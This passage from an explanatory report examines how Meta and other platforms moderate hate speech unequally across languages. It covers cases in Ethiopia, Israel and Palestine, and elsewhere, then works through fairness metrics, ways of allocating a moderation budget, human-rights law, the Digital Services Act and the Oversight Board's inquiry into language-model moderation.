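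Facebook also had too few reviewers. In 2021 it rated its own capacity to handle violent and inciting posts in Ethiopia at zero out of three. Amnesty says Meta could moderate only four of the country's 85 languages, but that comparison probably exaggerates the share of people left out, because most people speak one of a few languages. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don’t match demographic realities* puts the number of Amharic and Oromo speakers at almost 95 million. Facebook prioritized those two languages in the first half of 2021.

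Other posts stayed up because of policy. In a July 2021 post, the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer". Users shared it more than 8,000 times, and it was still visible in October 2023. Meta is unlikely to have missed it. The company has said it does not want to decide whether a politician's speech is appropriate, although it makes exceptions for posts that may incite violence.

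Amnesty mainly blames Facebook's recommendation algorithm. It ranked posts partly by how many comments and other interactions they were likely to attract, and internal documents suggest this favoured inflammatory posts. According to one document, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, opposed broad use of measures that would limit harmful posts without removing them. The company would not launch these measures if they substantially reduced interactions.

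Weak detection and this kind of ranking make each other worse. Suppose users write 1,000 abusive posts. The platform removes some before anyone sees them, and each remaining post gets 100 views, or 300 if the algorithm favours it.

| Share of abusive posts removed | Views with neutral ranking | Views if the algorithm favours abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 20% | 80,000 | 240,000 |

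In the worst case, raising removals to 80% would prevent 180,000 of the 240,000 views, and neutral ranking alone would prevent 160,000. Because these figures add up to more than the total, we can't assign weak detection a single share of the exposure. Haugen made a similar argument to Congress, saying that this form of ranking is dangerous without safety systems and that Facebook had not introduced those systems in most languages.

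A UN-appointed commission of experts also found signs that Facebook responded too slowly and had too few staff and inadequate language skills. It called for further investigation into how much online hatred had contributed to the violence. Meta told Amnesty that it "fundamentally disagree[d]" with the findings and that Ethiopia was a priority country, but said the lawsuit prevented a fuller reply. The plaintiffs want changes to the algorithm and a $1.6 billion fund for victims.

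### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021 led to complaints that Meta was silencing Palestinians. Its Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews moderation decisions, called for an outside investigation. Meta again hired the consultancy BSR, which interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, examined individual cases, and analysed internal data on posts in Arabic and Hebrew.

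BSR found wrongful removals and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Arabic had more wrongful removals per user, while Hebrew appeared to have more missed violations. It attributed the difference to several causes.

| Possible cause | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Meta had a classifier for hostile speech, but it was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic | Meta had no working classifier |
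| Reviewers | Too few for the surge in cases, and possibly unfamiliar with the dialect | Too few, after Meta lost Hebrew-speaking staff shortly before the fighting |
| Policy | Rules on terrorist groups affected Palestinians more, partly because Hamas governed Gaza | The same rules affected Israelis less |

The lack of a Hebrew classifier also affected Palestinians. The Middle East Institute describes widespread incitement against them in Hebrew, so they could have their own posts wrongly removed while Meta missed abuse aimed at them. Israelis also had posts wrongly removed and faced incitement in Arabic that stayed up.

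BSR could identify mistakes but not calculate reliable error rates, because Meta had no data on how common prohibited posts were in Israel and the Palestinian territories. More wrongful removals per user don't necessarily mean that the Arabic tools were less precise. If Meta removed 50 Arabic posts and 10 Hebrew posts per 1,000 users, and 10% of removals in each language were mistaken, Arabic speakers would suffer five wrongful removals per 1,000 users and Hebrew speakers one. Arabic speakers would still bear a heavier burden, but a more accurate classifier would not be the only way to reduce it.

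Meta's policies probably explain much of the unequal treatment of Palestinians. Its rules on dangerous organisations reflected American lists of terrorist groups, which focus disproportionately on Muslims, and made no exception for praising Hamas in its role as a government. The penalties were heavy, so a wrongful removal could also limit how many people saw the user's later posts. BSR found no evidence that Meta intended to treat Palestinians worse, but concluded that its policies and practices had that effect.

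During the fighting, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to refer to the mosque in Jerusalem. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Facebook blamed its algorithms for confusing the mosque with a militant group. BSR found instead that a worker at a contractor had added the hashtag to a blocklist while copying terms from a US Treasury list. Some users also thought Meta was suppressing Palestinian posts when a technical fault affected Instagram stories worldwide.

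### Error figures in the leaked documents

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, according to one of Haugen's documents, moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. According to another, reviewers had wrongly flagged 90% of a set of posts in Egyptian Arabic.

The Philadelphia Inquirer does not give the denominator for the 77% figure, so we cannot safely derive either a precision or a false-positive rate from it. Suppose moderators review 1,000 posts, 900 of them harmless. If they flag 100 posts and 77% of those flags are wrong, they have wrongly flagged 77 posts. If 77% is instead the share of harmless posts they flag, they have wrongly flagged 693.

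Both figures describe human reviewers, not automated detectors. The contractors did not sponsor work visas for their Arabic teams and hired mostly Moroccans, who often had to judge dialects they did not know well. Their office in Casablanca claimed it could handle "every dialect". According to BSR, Meta trained its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so the classifiers probably learned to repeat the reviewers' mistakes. Hiring reviewers who know the dialect would improve both human review and the data used to train detectors.

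According to the documents, Facebook had also erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed, though appealed removals are not representative of all Arabic removals.

Arabic speakers also went unprotected. Iraq had the region's highest reported volume of hate speech, yet reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi Arabic was "close to non-existent". ISD, a research group that reviewed some of the documents, concluded that Facebook's tools were missing violent hate speech in Arabic. *Does AI Understand Arabic?* (Elswah, 2023) calls this combination of excessive removal and neglect "inconsistent moderation".

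The evidence of missed hate speech is stronger for Afghanistan. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a document that put Facebook's action rate for hate speech there at 0.23%. If this is a share of all hate speech, as Kissane reads it, Facebook failed to act on more than 99% of it. Facebook had no list of slurs and code words in Dari or Pashto to build filters from. The Middle East Institute points out that where data is scarce, the people under attack often have to report abuse themselves. But Afghans who tried to report hate speech found the menus only in English.

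In India, weak detection and political caution may both have protected the same accounts. An undated study of posts by the Hindu nationalist group RSS said that without Hindi and Bengali classifiers, "much of this content is never flagged or actioned". It also cited "political sensitivities" as the reason for not proposing to designate the RSS for penalties. Facebook says it added hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020.

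Facebook's spending decisions affected all of these languages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites a 2020 summary in which 84% of the company's work against misinformation went to the United States. The figure covers misinformation, not abuse, but it indicates which countries had priority. Facebook replied that native speakers reviewed posts in more than 70 languages. Its human rights director, Miranda Sissons, told Platformer that the company followed UN guidance in putting the most severe risks first.

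The documents come from a whistleblower who wanted to expose failures, and most were written by employees trying to fix them. They are strong evidence that Facebook knew about particular problems before late 2021, but they do not measure its current systems, which rely increasingly on language models.

### What Meta changed for Arabic and Hebrew

BSR made 21 recommendations after the 2021 fighting. Meta (2023) listed the work on a Hebrew hostile-speech classifier as complete. According to the Middle East Institute, however, the company admitted internally soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data.

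Meta (2024) reported adding moderation resources for Hebrew and narrowing its ban on praise for dangerous organisations. In November 2024 it began sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change. It counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented.

Meta rejected BSR's recommendation to track how common attacks on particular groups were, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. Tracking them would have made progress easier to judge, but Meta dropped the work in 2025, citing limited resources. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 argued in *Israel and Palestine* in 2024 that Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine while inflammatory Hebrew posts were "running rampant". Meta has not published figures that could confirm or refute this.

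Even perfect detection would not remove unequal treatment written into the rules. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes internal Meta documents that required moderators to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but leave up "boycott Arab stores". The documents also showed that Meta had no measure of "policy precision" for Hebrew. Meta said it had other ways to check accuracy, including audits by Hebrew speakers.

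### Users of four less-resourced languages

Most people who experience poor moderation are not living through a war. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South* compares studies of moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. Over 18 months, the organisation interviewed users, moderators, activists and company representatives, and surveyed more than 560 frequent social media users online.

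Speakers of all four languages worried about hate speech, harassment and inconsistent moderation. Complaints about wrongful removal were especially common among Tamil and Quechua speakers, who were also more likely to believe that companies wanted to silence them. These reports give no error rates and cannot show whether a detector, a moderator or a rule was responsible.

Companies often gave moderators from one country posts from across their region, including posts in dialects they did not speak, and the researchers attribute many errors to this practice. Facebook's documents described the same problem in Casablanca. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to posts in their native language. Its users were largely satisfied, but the approach may not work on a much larger platform.

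Some Quechua speakers chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because they found that nobody moderated it. Quechua speakers also complained about wrongful removal. These accounts could both be true if platforms mainly removed their Spanish posts, images or videos. A lack of moderation gives the same freedom to people who abuse Quechua speakers. Thakur, who wrote the Quechua study, examines gender-based violence against Quechua women who create content in a special issue of the Journal of Online Trust and Safety (2026).

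These sources are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be. Mona Elswah worked on three of the four language studies, co-edited the special issue, and worked on the interviews with Shahid about the shortage of data in the same four languages.

In the same special issue, Gamage and colleagues studied deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. They write that deepfakes in South Asian languages stayed online after users reported them, while platforms removed English equivalents. As in Meareg Amare's case, the material had been reported, so a failure to find it cannot explain why it stayed up. Hooman and Hodson instead argue that the design of X amplifies harassment of queer Iranian activists living abroad.

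Language can also affect what happens when someone challenges a decision. Chala analysed 147 decisions by Meta's Oversight Board and found that English-language cases had an advantage in how the Board routed them, but not in their outcomes. The Board hears only a tiny selection of disputes, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary appeals, which Meta handles itself.

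## What would fair protection across languages require?

In principle, a platform can give every language the same miss rate and the same false-positive rate. But if hate speech is more common in some languages, the platform's flags will be right more often in those languages. No useful detector can then equalise both error rates and the share of flags that are right, unless it never flags a harmless post. Someone therefore has to decide which inequalities matter most and how much to spend on reducing them.

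### Five possible standards

| Standard | Requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal miss rates | The platform misses the same share of abusive posts in every language | Ignores wrongful removals |
| Equal false-positive rates | Harmless posts run the same risk of a flag in every language | A detector that flags nothing meets it |
| Equal precision | A flag is equally likely to be right in every language | Ignores abuse that nobody flags |
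| Equal exposure | Users see the same amount of abuse in every language | Allows weak moderation where abuse is rare |
| A minimum level | Both error rates stay below set limits in every language | Allows inequality above the minimum |

Researchers have also proposed measuring inequality with a single number. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) uses a definition of "linguistic fairness" that requires a model's loss to be the same in every language. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when a system works equally well in all languages and approaches 1 as inequality grows.

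A detector that caught only 10% of abuse in every language would score perfectly on both measures. If its developers then raised the share to 80% in English and 20% in Hausa, speakers of both languages would be better off, but the Gini coefficient would rise. The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle avoids this problem. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) explains that the principle favours whatever gives the least advantaged group the most in absolute terms. By that standard, the change would be an improvement.

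### Why the standards conflict

Suppose that in each of two languages, a detector misses 20% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of non-hateful posts. Hateful posts make up 1.7% of all posts in language A and 0.2% in language B.

| Per 100,000 posts | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,700 | 200 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 1,360 | 160 |
| Other posts flagged | 983 | 998 |
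| Precision | 58% | 14% |

A harmless post has the same 1% chance of being flagged in both languages. But if the platform deletes everything the detector flags, about six in seven deletions in language B are mistakes, compared with about two in five in language A.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the four quantities. With p for prevalence:

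false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

For the detector to reach a precision of 58% in language B with the same miss rate, its false-positive rate there would have to fall to 0.12%. Harmless posts in language A would then be almost nine times as likely to be flagged as those in language B. Catching more hate cannot close the gap in precision, because with a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that caught every hateful post in language B would still have a precision of only 17%.

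The equation comes from a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software was nearly twice as likely to rate Black defendants high-risk as white ones. The software's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that these findings could both be true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones.

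Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that doesn't depend on a threshold. Applied to languages, their three conditions are:

- Calibration: among posts with a score of 0.3, 30% are hateful in each language.
- Balance for hateful posts: their average score is the same in each language.
- Balance for other posts: their average score is the same in each language.

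All three can hold only if prevalence is equal or the detector can predict perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a language equals its prevalence, p. Write h for the average score of hateful posts and n for the average score of the others:

p = p × h + (1 − p) × n

n = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − h)

When scores are calibrated in two languages but hateful posts are more common in one, hateful posts can have the same average score in both languages, and other posts can too, only if prediction is perfect. Every hateful post would then score 1 and every other post 0. For example, if hateful posts average 0.5 in both languages, other posts must average 0.0086 in language A and 0.0010 in language B.

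Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can nearly hold only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This exception matters because hate speech is rare. The two averages for harmless posts differ by less than 0.01, so the conditions come close to holding. But across millions of posts, even a small difference affects many people, and the gap in precision, 58% against 14%, is large no matter how rare hate speech is.

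A separate threshold for each language can sometimes equalise both error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does this for two simulated groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brought its false-positive rate to 26.9%, matching the first group's. With separate thresholds, however, two posts with the same score may be treated differently because of their language.

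If a detector is worse in one language, a platform cannot equalise both false-positive and false-negative rates by adjusting thresholds unless it also makes the detector worse in the other language. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a perverse example using the COMPAS data. With a fixed threshold, making risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate lowered their false-positive rate, but it matched the rate for white defendants only once the estimates were barely better than random.

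### Which errors matter most?

What fair protection requires depends partly on what happens after a post is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also treats false positives as the more serious error in criminal risk assessment. Sending a post to a reviewer resembles screening, while automatic deletion is closer to detention, though far less serious. A platform that does both could reasonably apply a different standard to each.

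Unequal false-positive rates do not prove unfairness, according to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). Suppose a detector flags 10% of angry but harmless posts and 0.1% of calm ones in both languages. If 10% of harmless posts are angry in one language and 2% in the other, the false-positive rates are 1.1% and 0.3%, even though the detector treats each kind of post the same way in both languages. This argument doesn't apply to a detector that is worse at interpreting one language. The guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested ranked Arabic messages far less accurately than English ones. A different mix of messages is unlikely to explain that gap, because native speakers could tell the harmful messages from the harmless ones.

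A different problem with equal exposure is that it could let a platform leave a language unmoderated when hate is rare in it. Tonneau and colleagues treat exposure as the main outcome because hate does harm when people see it. In the example above, the detector misses hateful posts amounting to 0.34% of all posts in language A. With no moderation at all, hateful posts would make up 0.2% of posts in language B. The platform could therefore leave language B unmoderated until it had cut the miss rate in language A to about 12%. Average exposure across all users also hides attacks concentrated on a small group.

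A minimum level avoids the mathematical conflict, because a platform can meet limits on the miss rate and the false-positive rate at any prevalence. It is hard to set limits that are strict enough to protect people but achievable in languages with little data. If the limits apply only to miss rates, platforms could meet them by deleting too much.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a platform can hire 100 moderators for three languages and has no other moderation. A detector puts the most suspicious posts at the top of each moderator's queue. It works best in language X, so moderators working in X find more abuse per day than the others.

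| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers on the platform | 50 million | 30 million | 20 million |
| Posts per day | 8 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Abusive posts per day | 8,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Abusive posts each moderator removes per day | 80 | 50 | 25 |

The next table compares four ways of assigning moderators. "Expected harm" means assigning them in proportion to the number of abusive posts in each language. "Worst served first" means assigning each new moderator to the language where the platform removes the smallest share of abuse.

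| Rule | Moderators (X / Y / Z) | Abuse removed (X / Y / Z) | Total removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| By speakers | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50% / 17% / 17% | 6,000 |
| By posts | 80 / 10 / 10 | 80% / 6% / 8% | 7,150 |
| By expected harm | 40 / 45 / 15 | 40% / 25% / 13% | 5,825 |
| Worst served first | 25 / 45 / 30 | 25% / 25% / 25% | 5,000 |

Dividing by posts removes the most abuse of the four rules but leaves speakers of Y and Z with almost no protection. Putting all 100 moderators in X would remove even more, 8,000 posts a day. Serving the worst-off first gives equal protection but removes the least abuse. The differences in what a moderator can achieve are realistic, because in the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a comparable reduction in exposure.

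The best choice changes again if some abuse is more dangerous. If Y's speakers are at war and each abusive post there does three times as much harm, a moderator in Y prevents as much harm as removing 150 ordinary posts would, compared with 80 in X. To prevent the most harm, a platform would then send every moderator to Y. Judging severity requires people who know the language and the conflict, so estimates of severity are likely to be poorest where a platform has the fewest staff. Dividing moderators by number of posts has a related flaw, because people who stop posting out of fear reduce their language's share.

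*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) gives a formula for scoring a technology across languages, with an adjustable balance between large and small ones. Each language's weight is its number of speakers raised to a power, τ (tau). The formula multiplies that weight by the technology's performance in the language, as a share of the best possible performance, and adds up the results. When τ is 1, a language with 100 million speakers counts 100 times as much as one with a million. At 0.5 it counts ten times as much, and at 0 the two count equally.

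Blasi and colleagues used the formula to rank languages by how much better tools, such as translation and question answering, would help. With τ at 1, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish ranked high. Intermediate values favoured languages with many speakers but poor tools, such as Amharic, Bengali, Yorùbá and Oromo. Values near 0 favoured languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

Actual investment doesn't closely follow any of these rules. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of users did. According to *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many language models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Neither study measured abuse detection.

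### The argument from fixed costs

Some costs of moderation hardly depend on how many people speak a language. Someone has to write guidelines, label posts, test the detector and cover nights and weekends. If this work costs $1 million a year, it comes to 2 cents per user in a language with 50 million users and $10 in one with 100,000. The same money could protect far more people in the larger language.

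Spreading money evenly can defeat its purpose. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* describes a case in which ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but only 40 units are available. Equal shares of four would save nobody, while giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Similarly, assigning one moderator to each language might leave every language without cover at night.

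This argument is strong for languages with a few thousand users, but it does not explain the neglect of larger ones. In *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance*, Leung reports that Facebook had four Burmese-speaking moderators in 2015 for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. Leung argues that a focus on technology distracts from quicker remedies, such as changing policies and sharing resources more fairly. The number of languages is also smaller than it may seem. Facebook estimates that its users write in a little over 160 of the roughly 7,000 living languages, although software fails to recognise many small ones.

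Developers can share some fixed costs across languages and platforms. A multilingual model needs far fewer labelled examples in each language than a model trained from scratch, and many platforms can use the same labelled dataset. But each company then has a reason to wait for another to pay for the dataset, so a common fund or public grants might work better than leaving companies to act alone. Testing is harder to share, because only people who know a language can check the results in it.

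Large platforms can probably afford more than they spend. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to English-language hate would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's revenue. That estimate covers reviewers in the platform's largest language, so it is weak evidence about the cost of starting in a small one. Where a good detector would cost too much, a platform can still provide reporting forms in the language and pay a few trusted speakers to handle urgent cases. Some Afghans lacked even the forms, because they found the menus for reporting hate speech only in English.

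### One definition of hate, or many?

The fairness standards assume that people agree on what counts as hate. Suppose local annotators label 100 posts hateful, while a platform's global definition covers only 60 of them. If a detector catches 48 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40, it misses 20% of hateful posts by the global definition and 42% by the local one.

A single definition of abuse makes miss rates comparable across languages and treats people the same wherever they live. It can also protect minorities from local prejudice. If most speakers of a language consider insults against gay people acceptable, a definition based on majority opinion will not count those insults as abuse. Governments could influence local definitions too, so that criticism of a ruling party is labelled as hatred.

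The case for defining harm locally is that outsiders often don't recognise what harms a community's members. Shahid and colleagues argue that policies should describe the specific harms of poor moderation in each under-resourced setting instead of applying Western ideas of harm. They want platforms to publish recall and precision for low-resource languages, measured against locally defined benchmarks. Examples such as *madoadoa* support their argument. A global rule against dehumanising people could also cover that word, but only if someone who knew its local meaning explained it to the platform.

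Much of the dispute therefore concerns who decides the remaining cases. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* argues that public authorities such as the European Commission should not define the substance of the rules, because guarantees of free expression bind them directly. It proposes that they instead set up a procedure for civil society to develop the standards over time. This reduces the risk of state control. However, well-funded organisations may have more influence than speakers of a small language, and a community's best-known organisations may not represent its minorities.

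A platform could apply a core set of rules on threats and incitement worldwide, add local rules, and report separate miss rates for the core and the local rules. The core is easier to agree on. Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators agreed most about the most extreme hate speech, and they cite surveys in which public support for action against such speech is the most widespread.

### Is weak moderation better than none?

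A detector might catch half of the hateful posts in language B and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If 200 of every 100,000 posts are hateful, it flags 100 hateful posts and 4,990 harmless ones. If the platform deletes every flagged post, it removes about 50 harmless posts for every hateful one. If it sends the flagged posts to moderators instead, they can find half of the hateful posts by reading about 5% of all posts. A random 5% would contain only about ten hateful posts.

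The value of a weak detector therefore depends on whether people check its output. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports that in Nigeria, a small team could catch 60% of hateful tweets by reading the 1% of tweets that a classifier ranked most likely to be hateful. *HateDay* (2024) gives a lower figure, 20–40%, for most of the languages and countries it covers.

Platforms can also respond less drastically to an uncertain score. Tonneau and colleagues suggest reducing a post's visibility. Kiritchenko and colleagues discuss nudging, which can mean asking people to reconsider before they post, and quarantining, which holds back a suspected message until the recipient decides whether to read it. These measures make mistakes less harmful, but an author whose post is wrongly demoted may never find out and so may never appeal.

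Critics of automation worry about more than error rates. ECNL (2025), a civil-society organisation that works on civic freedoms, warns that language models misread irony, satire and reclaimed slurs, especially in languages other than English. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* objects to Meta's plan to replace most human moderation, and argues that weaker safety teams in the Global South can become a public safety issue. This objection to replacing people does not rule out software that helps them.

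Better detection also makes surveillance easier. Software that finds insults in Tigrinya can be retrained with different labels to find criticism of a government. People have some privacy by default when software can't process their language, which is one reason some Quechua speakers valued posting where nobody moderated. A government could press a platform to use its detector against dissidents or demand lists of accounts that the detector flagged.

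The risk is greatest for minorities whose government is hostile to them, who may also most need protection from abuse. Deleting scores soon after use and publishing government requests would reduce the danger, but neither would stop a determined state from building its own detector. Letting a weak detector delete posts automatically is hard to justify when nobody at the platform can read the language.

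### What human-rights standards require

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, supports both free expression and protection from abuse. Article 19 protects freedom of expression and allows restrictions only by law and for purposes such as protecting other people's rights or public order. Article 20 requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence on national, racial or religious grounds. Article 26 guarantees equal protection of the law and prohibits discrimination on several grounds, including language.

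*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) argues that under-moderation can breach the principle in Article 26, because it leaves the groups under attack with worse protection. It also points out that two models with the same average error rate can disagree about individual posts, so whether a post stays up may depend on an arbitrary choice between them. The paper considers a system discriminatory if these disagreements are more common for one group. The problem may be worse in languages with few labelled examples, because small changes in the training data can alter a model more.

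The treaty binds states, not companies. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should identify, prevent and mitigate human-rights abuses, but the principles are not legally binding. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) adds the right to take part in public affairs, under Article 25 of the treaty, and the right to a remedy. A user who can't read the notice about a removed post, or can't appeal in a language the reviewer understands, has little practical remedy.

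None of these standards sets an acceptable miss rate or specifies which error rate to equalise. But they make it hard to justify ignoring either type of error, or considering only the cost of supporting a language.

### The risk duties in the Digital Services Act

European law turns some of these principles into duties for the largest platforms. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires them to assess systemic risks in the EU at least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Meta's replacement of reviewers with language models could plausibly count as such a feature.

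The assessment must consider the platform's moderation systems and "specific regional or linguistic aspects" (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Unlike the duty to publish accuracy figures, this requirement is not limited to the EU's 24 official languages. A platform should therefore consider Arabic or Tigrinya speakers in Germany, but the law does not require it to assess risks to people in Ethiopia.

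Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. PPC Land's *systemic risk* explains that platforms must also consider how the measures themselves affect fundamental rights, because removing too much content is also a risk. The law firm Arthur Cox advises in *Digital Services Act* that platforms may need to invest more in certain languages, and gives Central and Eastern Europe during the war in Ukraine as an example. This is the firm's interpretation of the duty, and Article 35 sets no minimum for staff or accuracy.

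The duty's effect depends on enforcement. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and the measures against them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first report as largely a descriptive compilation. Regulators also lack comparable evidence because many platforms have not reported accuracy by language, which the rules require.

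### The Oversight Board's inquiry into language models

Before Meta expanded its use of AI, its Oversight Board published *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, which called on companies to share the benefits of new models fairly among users worldwide. The Board also said companies must not judge a model only by English tests, or by combined tests that give English too much weight. Under that rule, Meta's report of 13% fewer errors would not be enough without results for individual languages.

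The paper questioned whether a model trained mainly on machine-translated English could understand cultural or humorous nuances in Amharic. It also described a failure in Polish, a better-resourced language. Meta's automated systems did not recognise a post that urged transgender people to kill themselves. The post combined a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag with a phrase about curtains that hang themselves.

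When Meta announced its new systems in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs were cautiously positive. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues listed better moderation in low-resource languages among the possible benefits. They asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

The Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry on 1 October 2026. Its announcement, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), asks the public for research on language models in low-resource languages and for ways to test and audit such systems and decide which cases go to human reviewers. It sets no standard for any language. One response, from CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that monitors online antisemitism, warns that coded phrases and manipulation across languages can make hateful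 posts look harmless. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it could examine the system's errors by language, an opportunity outside researchers do not have.
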